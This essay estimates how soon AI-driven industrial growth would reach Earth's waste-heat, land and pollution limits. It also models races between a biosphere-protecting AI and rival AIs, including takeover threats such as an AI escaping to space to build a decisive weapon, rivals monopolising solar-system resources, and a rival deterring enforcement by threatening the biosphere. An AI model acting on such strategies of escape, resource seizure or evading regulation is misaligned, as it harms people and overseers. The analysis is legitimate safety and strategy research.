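### How much heat can Earth take?

People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Earth's surface is about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the average is

2 × 10¹³ W ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 0.04 W/m²

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, reach the same figure and compare it with the 2.7 W/m² that human greenhouse gases now add. Waste heat is therefore a negligible cause of global warming today. But it grows with industry, and would reach 1 W/m² at only about 25 times its present level. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds nearly 4 W/m². Waste heat would match that after energy use grew to about 100 times today's level, or between six and seven doublings.

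Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming from the balance between the heat Earth takes in and the heat it radiates:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q ÷ (S(1 − A)))^¼ − 1]

Here T₀ is the present average temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 W/m²), and A is the fraction of sunlight Earth reflects (about 0.3).

| Waste heat (W/m²) | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings from today | Warming by the formula |
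|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4.6 | 0.3°C |
| 4 | 100 | 6.6 | 1.2°C |
| 20 | 500 | 9 | 6°C |
| 170 | 4,300 | 12 | 42°C |
| 430 | 11,000 | 13.4 | 85°C |

Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6°C is enough to collapse global biodiversity, because heat-tolerant species die out when the species they depend on do. At around 42°C, Earth could start losing its water to space. In the last row, the average surface temperature reaches 100°C, which Nachtrieb and Smith call the Kelvin limit in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026).

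The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, so it probably understates the warming. Climate scientists' best estimate for doubled carbon dioxide is about 3°C once the climate has had time to respond, compared with 1.2°C without feedbacks. If feedbacks amplified the warming from waste heat by a similar factor, it would reach the 6°C threshold at about 200 times today's energy use instead of 500.

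A limit of 100 times today's energy use is generous to industry, since the resulting 3°C of warming would devastate coral reefs. Machines that didn't need living things could double energy use nearly seven more times beyond that limit before Earth's surface reached 100°C. A protector of the biosphere gives up that additional growth on Earth.

Efficiency gains don't delay the limit for long if industry keeps growing. If every factory used half as much energy for the same output, industry could double only once more before reaching the same limit. Balbi and Lingam similarly find that cutting waste heat tenfold changes their timescales only modestly, since it allows only a little over three more doublings.

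The amount of heat that industry adds also depends on its energy source. Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it is new heat. Most of the sunlight that reaches a solar panel would have warmed the planet anyway, so the panel adds only the heat from sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that on a planet reflecting 30% of its sunlight, perfectly black panels would add heat equal to 30% of the power they supply.

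That calculation assumes panels that turn all the sunlight they absorb into usable power. A more realistic panel turns a quarter of it into electricity, so it absorbs 4 joules of sunlight for each joule of electricity. Ground that reflects a fifth of the sunlight would have absorbed 3.2 of those joules anyway, so the panel adds 0.8 joules of heat. In a bright desert that reflects 40%, it would add 1.6. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds 3 joules of heat for each joule of electricity, including the joule of electricity itself, which becomes heat when used. Switching from nuclear to solar power could therefore allow one or two more doublings. Satellites that beamed solar power down to Earth would lose much of this advantage, because they would bring in sunlight that would otherwise miss the planet.

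An AI could also cool the planet by blocking sunlight. Earth absorbs about 240 W/m² from the Sun, so blocking 1.7% of it would offset 4 W/m² of waste heat. A shade in space would need an area of at least two million square kilometres to do this. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere would take fewer resources, but they would need constant replacement and might change rainfall. Both methods work better for small amounts of waste heat, because plants need sunlight and offsetting 20 W/m² would mean blocking 8% of it.

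### Land, water, minerals and pollution

Land would limit a solar-powered economy before heat did. Averaged over day and night, a solar farm might produce about 40 watts per square metre. Supplying today's total energy use would then take 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. Supplying 100 times as much would take a third of all the land on Earth, about as much as farming uses now. Giving 5% of the land to solar farms would supply about 15 times today's energy use, or nearly four doublings. Nuclear power needs far less land but adds more heat, so an AI that uses it to spare a grassland moves closer to the heat limit.

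Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a disaster that could happen without anyone intending harm. Robots come to dominate the economy, and covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people rises because it doesn't affect machines. Most of the remaining humans starve. Solar panels would presumably replace forests too, and probably sooner, since forests earn less than farms.

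Fresh water is already scarce in many places where people want to build, but this scarcity is one of the easier problems to solve with technology. Factories can cool themselves with air or seawater, and desalination takes about 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. At that rate, desalinating all the fresh water people now withdraw would use about 7% of the world's energy. The AI would still have to dispose of the brine and avoid heating coastal waters, because local warming can kill a reef even if the global average temperature hardly changes.

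Minerals are a weaker constraint than people often assume. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, finds that there are enough to supply an economy much bigger than today's. Mining accounts for roughly a hundredth of output, so growth would slow only slightly even if extraction became far more expensive. Oil is the exception. A few rare elements could also run short in particular designs. Part 4 of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, for a fast-growing system of advanced solar panels, demand for caesium and iodine would exceed known reserves at around 100 trillion watts, about five times today's energy use. Seawater contains more iodine, and other panel designs may not need caesium. Copper would become a constraint only after panels covered most of the land.

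Ore is not about to run out, which is good for industry but not for the biosphere. Scarcity won't stop mining, so somebody has to decide which places to leave alone.

Pollution grows with output unless factories become cleaner. To hold total pollution at today's level while output grew a hundredfold, factories would have to release 99% less per unit of output. Machines can capture many pollutants at the source, but somebody has to check what still comes out. According to a report excerpted in climate campaigner Bill McKibben's *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, data-centre companies don't have to disclose how much they use or discharge of certain fluorinated chemicals, some of which break down into compounds that are accumulating worldwide.

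| Limit | When it would start to bind | What could ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | Already binding | Solar or nuclear power |
| Fresh water | Already binding in dry places | Air cooling, desalination |
| Pollution | Already binding in places | Capture at the source, safer materials |
| Rare elements | After two or three doublings for some designs | Other designs, poorer ores |
| Land for solar panels | After about four doublings, if panels get 5% of land | Better panels, nuclear power |
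| Waste heat | After six or seven doublings | Sunshades, industry off Earth |

Carbon dioxide is the most urgent problem. If fossil fuel use doubled every year, carbon dioxide would reach twice its pre-industrial level in a little over five years, and much of it would stay in the air for centuries. An AI that exceeded the heat limit could at least stop producing waste heat by switching off the machines, though the oceans would take much longer to cool and dead reefs would not revive.

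### How soon could industry reach the heat limit?

According to Naudé's *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026), energy use has grown by about 2.3% a year. At that rate it would take about 200 years to grow a hundredfold, so the question is urgent only if AI makes industry grow much faster.

The supply of workers normally limits growth, because a company can build a second factory but can't manufacture the people to run it. If robots could do physical work, factories could make their own workforce, and industry could grow as fast as it could copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect this to happen in stages. At first, AI would organise firms more efficiently and direct human workers, telling each one how to do the job better. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. If energy use rose in proportion, this stage alone would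 use up half the doublings available before the heat limit.

Robots would then start building robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time by comparing the value US manufacturers add in a year ($2.6 trillion) with the value of their buildings and machines ($5.4 trillion). This suggests that industry could reproduce itself in about two years, and they think good AI management could cut that to a year or less. The doubling time would shrink as robots became cheaper to make. They base an upper limit on speed on biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

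Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses much more detailed data. The US government publishes tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and separate tables of the equipment each one owns. From these he calculates how fast the whole system could grow if robots replaced workers and all output went into expansion. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that with factories running around the clock, except for maintenance, the system could grow at a rate of 0.79 a year, doubling every ten or eleven months. Part 3 adds cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the best production methods from past decades, which shortens the doubling time to four to eight months.

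Other analysts expect far slower growth. RAND found that fully autonomous AI would add an average of 3.8 percentage points more to annual economic growth than AI that only assists people. If energy use grew by 6% a year as a result, it would double every 12 years. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, criticises the economic models behind the fastest forecasts. It still predicts that AI will speed up growth, but by orders of magnitude less than they do.

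| Growth assumption | Doubling time | Time to reach 100 times today's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth in energy use | 30 years | 200 years |
| Growth of 6% a year | 12 years | 80 years |
| Binder, solar power with batteries | 18 months | 10 years |
| Binder, today's mix of fuels | 10–11 months | 6 years |
| Binder, faster production methods | 4–8 months | 2–4 years |
| Robots that reproduce as fast as rats | 6 weeks | 9 months |

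These times assume that energy use grows as fast as industry and that growth starts at full speed. Growth would actually start more slowly, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If total energy use followed that path and then doubled every 18 months, it would reach the limit about 13 years after AI became able to do human work. Naudé estimates that reaching a much hotter limit would take about 26 years from the invention of superintelligence.

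There are good reasons to doubt the faster rows. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note. A single kind of machine that was hard to copy could also hold back everything else, and readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested advanced computer chips as one such bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment his economy needs, so it could afford to overbuild chip factories. His reply addresses cost better than time, since nobody has tried to double such a complicated supply chain every year. Binder agreed with another reader that the four hours of batteries assumed in his solar case aren't nearly enough to keep factories running on solar power.

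One reader asked who would buy all these goods. If people stay in control and have what they want, they might stop expanding industry well short of any physical limit. Others answered that countries could always spend more on an arms race. Binder also expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with each other. How soon industry reaches the heat limit therefore depends partly on how much countries and companies compete.

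The highest projections also assume a ceiling on energy use that is too high to protect the biosphere. Davidson and Hadshar calculate how many robots Earth could hold by assuming they run on 5% of the sunlight reaching it, or about 10¹⁶ watts, which is five times the heat limit used here. If the energy came from fusion, the formula gives a warming of nearly 6°C. Solar panels with 25% efficiency would have to cover at least a fifth of the planet's surface, equivalent to more than two-thirds of its land area. Carl Shulman uses a similar range of 5–10% in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Both figures are reasonable guesses at what Earth could power, but protecting the biosphere would require stopping several doublings earlier.

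### What would the precautions cost?

Binder's model can be used to estimate roughly how much several precautions to protect nature would slow economic growth, though he didn't set out to measure this. The largest effect comes from giving up fossil fuels. The model's growth rate falls from 0.79 a year to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and batteries. After five years at those rates, an economy would be 52 times its original size with fossil fuels, about 12 times with nuclear power and between 9 and 10 times with solar.

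That comparison is too favourable to fossil fuels, because an economy that burned them would soon run short of cheap oil. Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large would use most of what remains. If extracting oil and gas took five times as much equipment, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.58 per year, or 18-fold in five years. It would then be about twice the size of the solar economy, rather than five times. Coal would last much longer, and an AI that didn't care about the climate could use it.

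Better technology might remove even this gap. In Part 4 of his series, Binder designs a solar power system for a world with abundant robot labour. It uses as little material as possible and lasts only a year, since a fast-growing economy would soon replace it. He estimates that in ten days to a month, the system could produce enough energy to copy itself and the factories that make it. With such a system, the AI would have little reason to burn coal. The AI would therefore give up the most by protecting the climate early on, before anyone had built such panels.

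Careful mining would slow growth less. Miners could avoid valuable ecosystems, dig poorer ores on barren ground and clean up their waste. If this made all mining except oil, gas and coal five times as capital-intensive, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.72, based on adding up the separate effects in Binder's model. Each doubling would take about a month longer.

Delay can reduce growth more. In the model, a new building ties up steel and concrete until it comes into use. If the average wait rises from six months to two years, the growth rate falls from 0.66 to 0.48. (The 0.66 is below 0.79 because it already includes some delays.) But this applies only to delays after construction begins. An AI that surveyed a site for rare beetles before ordering any steel would lose very little growth, provided it surveyed enough sites in advance. A regulator who halted half-finished factories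 to give the beetles the same protection would slow growth much more.

These figures probably leave out part of the cost. Binder's data come from the United States in 2017, so they already include the cost of the filters, permits and waste treatment that American law required. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, which introduces an interview with him, also describes yearly doubling as possible even with heavy regulation. An AI that ignored those rules could presumably grow somewhat faster than 0.79, but it is hard to say how much faster because there are no good data on a modern economy without environmental law.

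The precautions above slow each doubling, but none of them removes the heat limit, which stops the doublings on Earth altogether.

### What do today's data centres show?

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, are the part of this industry that already exists. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. Nachtrieb and Smith put recent growth at about 15% a year. That is fast, but data centres still account for only about a quarter of one percent of all the energy people use.

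If data centres kept growing at 15% a year and nothing else grew, they alone would reach the heat limit in about 70 years. Nachtrieb and Smith's best-known figure is that Earth's surface would boil in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before then. The calculation also requires a 22,000-fold increase, so it makes sense only if all the world's energy use grows as fast as AI's has. The same increase in data centres alone would add only about 2 W/m².

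Environmental rules sometimes slow data centres. In February 2024, a Chilean environmental court partly reversed the permit for a data centre Google planned in Santiago, and asked the company to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer supplying its cooling water. Google later said it would restart the application process with an air-cooled design. The rule delayed the project, but the change in cooling technology would reduce its need for scarce water.

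But one delayed building is weak evidence about a fully automated economy. Google had data centres in many other countries, so the ruling didn't restrain its total growth the way a planetary limit would. The dispute was about one city's water, which engineers know how to save, but they have no similarly easy way to avoid waste heat. People also still did nearly all the planning and construction. Future AI might prepare an environmental assessment in an afternoon, or it might make the stakes so high that governments stopped asking for one. Binder expects rules in one place to push construction into neighbouring places, which would collect the profits.

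### Could industry move off the planet?

The most complete remedy is to move the industry that produces the heat off Earth. The physicist Gerard O'Neill argued in the 1970s for moving industry into space, where sunlight is constant and there is no biosphere to damage. Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, said in 2016 that Earth should eventually be zoned for homes and light industry. Balbi and Lingam describe moving energy-intensive work off the planet as one way for a civilization to keep growing without making its planet uninhabitable.

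Shulman expects computing to be among the first industries to leave Earth. Computer chips have little need to be here, and their output weighs nothing. A research team running on satellites could send down a drug design by radio and release its heat in space. By his estimate, the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much room as Earth for collecting solar energy and getting rid of heat.

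Companies have started putting computing in orbit on a very small scale. A Chinese company launched 12 computing satellites in May 2025, the first of a planned network of thousands. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in data centres, and ran a small language model on it. Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites.

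Cost is the main obstacle to putting data centres in orbit. Google's researchers calculated that launching a data centre would cost roughly as much as powering one on the ground if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s. Prices in 2025 were well over $1,000 per kilogram. Radiation also damages chips in orbit, and broken chips are hard to replace.

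Cooling a data centre in space is awkward but possible. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A flat radiator at 27°C sheds about 800 watts per square metre from its two faces. A data centre using a billion watts, similar to the largest on Earth, would need more than a square kilometre of radiator. Its solar panels would already cover about three square kilometres, so the radiators would add to the structure but not make up most of it.

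Moving computers into orbit wouldn't be enough if most of the heat came from heavy industry. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres make up only 0.5% of output, while construction makes up nearly 20% and machinery 17%. A steel mill is much harder to put in orbit than a chip, and customers on Earth want its steel. Orbital computing would help far more in a world like the one Shulman describes, where most energy goes to running far more AI minds than the factories need.

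Rockets also could not carry a whole industry up from the ground. Even at an optimistic 10 kilograms of space equipment for each kilowatt it used, moving an industry as large as the heat limit allows would mean launching 20 billion tonnes, about ten times the world's yearly steel production. Each launch would also release heat on Earth. A rocket the size of SpaceX's Starship burns roughly a thousand tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes of cargo, releasing as much energy as that cargo would use in two months. An AI would do better to launch a small set of factories that could build the rest from material on the Moon, asteroids or Mercury, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan.

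How long Earth's limits would hold back industry depends mostly on how early factories in space start. Suppose they start with a billion watts of capacity when industry on Earth uses 2 × 10¹³ watts, and both double every year. Industry on Earth reaches the heat limit after almost seven years, when the factories in space are still 20,000 times smaller. They need another 14 years to catch up, and total industry hardly grows for most of that time. A lower limit, such as one on land for solar panels, would stop growth on Earth sooner but hold back total industry for just as long, because industry in space would still be 20,000 times smaller then.

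Starting with more factories in space shortens the wait. If the AI had 20 million tonnes of working factories there when Earth reached the heat limit, they would need ten doublings instead of 14. Launching them all from Earth in one year would take more than 500 Starship-sized flights a day, whereas all countries together made about 300 orbital launches in the whole of 2025. If the factories doubled every four months, ten doublings would take a little over three years. If each doubling took two years because nobody had yet learned to smelt metal in a vacuum, ten would take 20 years.

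If industry doubles every year, an agent protecting the biosphere should expect Earth's limits to hold back its growth for about a decade, or longer if it doesn't start building elsewhere until it reaches them.

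## Could a rival that ignores the biosphere overtake one that protects it?

An AI with no rivals could stop growing for a decade and lose almost nothing, because the stars would still be there afterwards. But if industry can double every year, a rival that kept growing would become about a thousand times larger in that decade. As Christiano noted, a delay of a few days matters far more to one competitor than to society as a whole.

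Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks a slight motivation would usually be enough for an AI to keep people alive, but he makes a matching exception. It may not be enough if several AIs are in a massive industrial race that they can't coordinate to slow, and any AI that protected people would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by doing so. An AI would have to give up more to leave Earth intact than to keep people alive, so the exception is even more important for the biosphere.

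### How much share does a delay cost?

Suppose two actors own all the world's industry. The protector, which spares the biosphere, starts with a share s, and the rival has the rest, 1 − s. Both can double their industry in a time τ. At some point the protector stands still for a time d while the rival carries on, so the protector misses d/τ doublings. Its new share is

s × 2^(−d/τ) ÷ (s × 2^(−d/τ) + 1 − s)

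| Doublings lost | Protector starts with 99% | Starts with 90% | Starts with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 98% | 82% | 33% |
| 3 | 93% | 53% | 11% |
| 6.6 | 50% | 8% | 1% |
| 12 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

A protector that starts with 99% of industry still has about 98% after losing one doubling to delay. It starts 99 times larger than its rival, so the rival needs log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 doublings to draw level. The protector's share then falls quickly, to about 2% after 12 lost doublings. A protector that starts level with its rival falls from a half to a third after a single lost doubling. Both sides grow at the same rate once the delay is over, so the protector never regains the lost share.

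How far a protector falls behind depends on how many times industry doubles during the delay, so a delay given in months means little without the doubling time. Christiano and Greenblatt guessed that keeping people alive would cause a delay of about a month. If industry doubles every year, a month's delay reduces an evenly matched protector's share from 50% to 49%. If industry doubles every week, the same delay reduces it to 5%, and even a protector that began with 99% falls to 83%.

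### Slower growth and a ceiling on Earth

Most precautions slow growth for years rather than pausing it once. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the danger with two investors who start with $50 each. One doubles the money every year and the other triples it. After ten years the slower investor has less than 2% of their combined wealth, and that share keeps shrinking towards zero.

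The growth rates from Binder's model suggest roughly how quickly a rival could overtake a protector. Suppose the rival grows at 0.79 a year, his figure for today's mix of fuels, and the protector takes one of three precautions.

| Precaution | Protector's growth rate | Share after 5 years, from 99% | Share after 5 years, from 50% | Time for a 1% rival to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful mining | 0.72 | 99% | 41% | 66 years |
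| Nuclear power instead of fossil fuels | 0.50 | 96% | 19% | 16 years |
| Solar power and batteries instead of fossil fuels | 0.45 | 95% | 15% | 14 years |

The last two rows are too favorable to the rival, because its cheap oil would soon run out. At Binder's rate for costlier oil and gas, 0.58 a year, the rival would need about 35 years to catch up with a solar-powered protector that started with 99%.

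Either way, the protector's slower growth alone wouldn't let so small a rival overtake it before industry reached the heat limit. At the rates in the table, the solar-powered protector and its rival would together reach that limit after about ten years, with the protector still holding roughly three-quarters of all industry. The protector would then have to stop expanding on Earth, and the rival, which could keep growing, would draw level in about a year and a half.

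However, the protector may not lose much in the long run if both are already building in space. Suppose the protector owns 99% of the factories in space when it stops growing on Earth. Those factories can keep doubling as fast as the rival's. Once industry in space is far larger than industry on Earth, the protector will own about 99% of all industry, even if the rival has covered the Earth with smelters. The limit on growth on Earth permanently reduces the protector's share only if the rival can turn its extra industry there into something useful elsewhere, such as more rockets, more factories to launch, or an army.

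So far both sides have grown at steady rates. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers growth that keeps speeding up, because output pays for AI workers and robots that produce still more output. Its simple model is

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an actor's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. In this model the larger actor always grows faster, so its lead keeps widening.

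This favors a protector with a large majority of output. A rival with 1% would start out growing 99 times more slowly than the protector, which could stop growing for 196 of its initial doubling times before the rival caught up. A protector with 60% could stop for only one doubling time. If it stopped for longer, the rival would become larger and keep growing faster until the protector's share of output was almost zero.

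The formula assumes that the two sides neither trade nor copy each other. Forethought thinks copying is a serious objection, since laggards can adopt technologies that the leader had to invent. A small rival that copied the majority's machines might grow about as fast as the majority, which would shrink the protector's cushion back towards 6.6 doublings. Copying would also help a protector that had fallen behind, if there were still resources left to claim.

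### Can the first actor in space shut others out?

Forethought points out that a country could use a temporary lead to claim the resources of the solar system. If each country took space resources in proportion to its output, expansion wouldn't enlarge anyone's share, but it would make the existing shares permanent. A country that fell behind and later caught up in technology might find that others had already claimed the sunlight.

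If whoever first builds a large industry in space can exclude everyone else, the protector's loss is all or nothing instead of gradual. The next table compares the two cases for a protector that loses one doubling.

| Protector's starting share | Lead in doublings | Final share if the two divide space | Final share if the first takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.6 | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 82% | 100% |
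| 60% | 0.6 | 43% | 0% |
| 50% | 0 | 33% | 0% |

Exclusion therefore helps a protector that has a comfortable lead and is willing to shut its rival out, but it ruins a protector with a narrow lead.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that early movers in space would have a large advantage. In its example, an actor launches solar collectors and uses their power to mine asteroids for material to build more. After four years the first batch has grown about 80-fold. A second actor who noticed only then would have to launch 80 times as much to catch up. If the first had spent $500 million, the second would need $40 billion, and might not be able to build that many collectors in time. An 80-fold lead is a little over six doublings, which a protector with 99% of the world's industry could just about match.

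The essay also describes how an actor could take sunlight from a rival by building collectors closer to the Sun, putting the rival's in the shade. Each could keep moving closer than the other until the heat became unmanageable, and the actor with the most heat-resistant design might end up with most of the power. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it sets no limit on how much sunlight anyone may collect.

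Some of these effects are doubtful. The essay's author is only about 20% sure that anyone could hide such a project by passing it off as asteroid mining, and doesn't think it would stay hidden for long. One reader replied that the technology is so far from ready that developing it quickly would take a bigger effort than the Apollo programme, and nobody could keep that secret. Another doubted that any faction would get a long head start, since any faction with self-copying factories would know that waiting a year meant losing. This objection is weaker if one faction has a reason to wait, as one protecting the biosphere might.

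A rival might also try to trap others on Earth by filling orbit with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* finds that this probably wouldn't work. Even a fairly severe chain of accidental collisions would make launches through the debris into outer space barely more expensive. A rival that started such a chain deliberately could close some routes for a while, but would be unlikely to block departure altogether without putting vastly more material into orbit. In the discussion under *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, the researcher who had looked into deliberate debris wrote that it was a much smaller problem than it first seemed.

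Protecting the biosphere is no reason to expand slowly in space, because mining an asteroid does not harm it. If anything, a protector should leave Earth earlier than its rival, since it will run out of room there sooner. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that defenders who stay on Earth could lose to an AI that escapes and gathers enough resources in space to build a decisive weapon. A protector that held back in space as well as on Earth would take that risk with no benefit to the biosphere.

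### Why one side's restraint doesn't protect a shared planet

Even if a protector could accept a smaller share, it couldn't save the biosphere by holding back, because its rivals' industry would affect the same atmosphere. Greenblatt notes that if several AIs have some power and only some of them want a fast industrial expansion, it will happen anyway unless the others coordinate with them or fight them.

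Suppose industry has reached the waste-heat limit of 100 times today's energy use, with the protector using 99 units and the rival using 1. If the protector stops growing in order to protect the biosphere, the rival catches up after 6.6 more doublings. Total energy use is then about 200 times today's, which could be enough to collapse global biodiversity anyway.

The protector could instead keep the total at 100 by shutting down its own factories as the rival built more. After three doublings, the rival would use 8 units and the protector could use 92. After six, the rival would use 64 and the protector 36. Soon after that, the protector would have nothing left to switch off, and the planet would start to warm anyway.

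Some assets are less exposed. A protector that owns a valley can guard it against miners, whatever the rest of the world does, but can't keep out warm air, acid rain or rising seas. Guarding borders may therefore satisfy people who value one particular mountain for much longer than it satisfies people who value coral reefs or the biosphere as a whole.

If everyone's industry affects an asset, its protector has to stop the rival, reach a deal with it, or lose the asset. Which of these is realistic depends on why the rival is racing.

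### Races nobody wants and rivals who want to race

Carlsmith devoted much of his July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, to separating two problems that he thinks people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves all the competitors worse off than they could have been. For example, two countries that fear each other build huge arsenals, though both would prefer smaller ones, or several civilizations burn most of the universe's resources in a rush to claim them. He is fairly optimistic about solving this problem through coordination, because everyone would like the race to end and better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

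In the second, some values have a built-in competitive advantage over others. His main example is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn it all to get to the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer would see that as a waste of material for paperclips, so it might agree to a truce under which nobody burns galaxies. The locust wouldn't agree, because it wants to burn them.

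Carlsmith also separates an AI's labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. He compares them to a security guard, a parent who hires the guard, and the children asleep upstairs. Good AI might make the guard as capable as any burglar, but the guard would still have to protect the children. A paperclip maximizer has nothing comparable to protect, because it can make its paperclips after the fighting is over. The biosphere already exists, so defending it would remain a burden even if alignment put AI at no disadvantage.

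A simple calculation shows which of his two problems a race over Earth would be. Suppose each side starts with half the world's industry, and a side that holds back alone falls one doubling behind. Each side scores one point for every percent of the world's industry it ends up with, plus a bonus if the biosphere survives, which happens only if both hold back.

| Bonus for a living biosphere | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
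|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80 | 67 | 33 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 67 | 33 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 67 | 33 | 50 |

When both sides have a bonus of 30, each does best by holding back, as long as it trusts the other to do the same. They need good information more than punishments. With a bonus of 10, each would gain by cheating while the other holds back (67 against 60), though both end up worse off if both cheat. This is the first of Carlsmith's problems and calls for an agreement with penalties. The temptation to cheat disappears once the bonus exceeds about 17.

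A side with a bonus of zero doesn't care about the biosphere. Its share is 50% whether both sides race or both hold back, so it neither gains nor loses from mutual restraint. If it is patient, it should accept a reliable agreement if it gets something small in return. A locust, by contrast, minds the delay itself, so it prefers that both sides race, and no agreement to go slowly can satisfy it.

The table also gives the protector a reason to race. If its rival is racing, the protector scores 50 by racing and 33 by holding back, however much it values the biosphere, because holding back alone wouldn't save it. This assumes the damage is all or nothing. If restraint by one side would still save half of the world's species, the protector has a reason to hold back even against a racing rival, and the rival has less to fear.

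In the discussion after the talk, Carlsmith admitted that it is a little unfair to test good values against a rival he has chosen for its advantages. The process that produces real competitors may never produce a locust. That is a fair reason for optimism about galaxies but not much of one about Earth, where a rival only has to be indifferent to forests to have an advantage over someone who protects them. Most of the AIs in the literature on instrumental goals are indifferent in this way.

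Carlsmith's remedy for the second problem is to prevent or constrain the competition. That could mean banning the creation of locust-like agents, or limiting space colonization, population growth, new technology and armies. He finds this frightening, and compares it to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who support central control tend to imagine the best version of it, but may get one that is totalitarian, or merely stagnant and incompetent. Central control might also fail, since the controllers would need great foresight and would have to keep their own values from drifting. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of constraint, at least on locust-like agents.

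One of Carlsmith's readers thought he was too worried, and put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at perhaps 80%. If it is easier, locusts could take only what nobody else had claimed. The reader concluded that letting them run free would lose about a fifth of the future's value on average. Carlsmith had said in the talk that he was surprised how confident people are that defence is easier. Even if the reader is right, an advantage for defenders in distant galaxies would not protect the biosphere, because the rivals threatening it would be on Earth too.

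Protecting Earth requires less control than Carlsmith has in mind. The rules could limit only what anyone does on Earth, based on effects that inspectors can measure, such as heat and pollution, and leave everyone free to think, reproduce and build elsewhere. But whoever enforced them would need enough power to shut down any factory on the planet where everyone lives, and might well use that power for purposes other than protecting the biosphere.

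### Can a majority stop the rival?

Christiano replies to worries about unscrupulous agents that a majority can stop them, so it doesn't need to match them. A protector with 99% of the world's industry could spend the equivalent of its rival's entire industry on inspectors and police while giving up only about 1% of its own.

A trade embargo might be enough to stop such a rival without force. No country today can make everything that growth requires. Forethought gives the example of advanced chips, whose production involves essential steps in many countries. In its illustration, even an economy with more than half the world's output might see that output fall to a third of its previous level if it suddenly stopped trading. An embargo would hurt a rival with 1% of world output far more. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that even a small nation could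 outgrow everyone else, but only if it had a sizeable head start in improving its AI and the others neither attacked it nor cut off its trade.

Countries have used trade restrictions to protect their shared planet before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Every country has now joined. This was an easy case, though, because substitutes were available and no country hoped to dominate the world by continuing to use the old chemicals.

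A majority of industry is useful only if its owners act together. If 99 groups each hold 1%, every group would rather that another paid for the embargo, and some may prefer to join the race. They may also fear that a coalition will turn on its own members. In Forethought's example, 100 people hold equal shares of the economy. Once 51 of them have joined up and outgrown the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who see this coming may refuse to join the first coalition. Similarly, a coalition that halts one country's factories to save the biosphere could later halt a member's factories for a worse reason. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology or AI-enforced commitments could hold a coalition together, and a sincere wish to keep Earth alive might do so too.

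A majority also has to be able to coerce the rival. A country that depends on imported chips is easy to pressure, but an AI with its own supply chain in the asteroid belt isn't, especially if defence is easier than attack in space. The rival might also be able to deter enforcement by threatening the biosphere that the majority wants to protect.

These difficulties all grow with time, so enforcement should be easiest early. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they own. In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, early leads sometimes faded as the follower caught up and sometimes compounded into extreme dominance. The follower gained much more by intervening while the gap was small. Intervention generally did little good once the leader's AI was speeding up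 its own improvement, but the follower could often still delay or prevent dominance if the leader's advantage came from reinvested profits and accumulated hardware.

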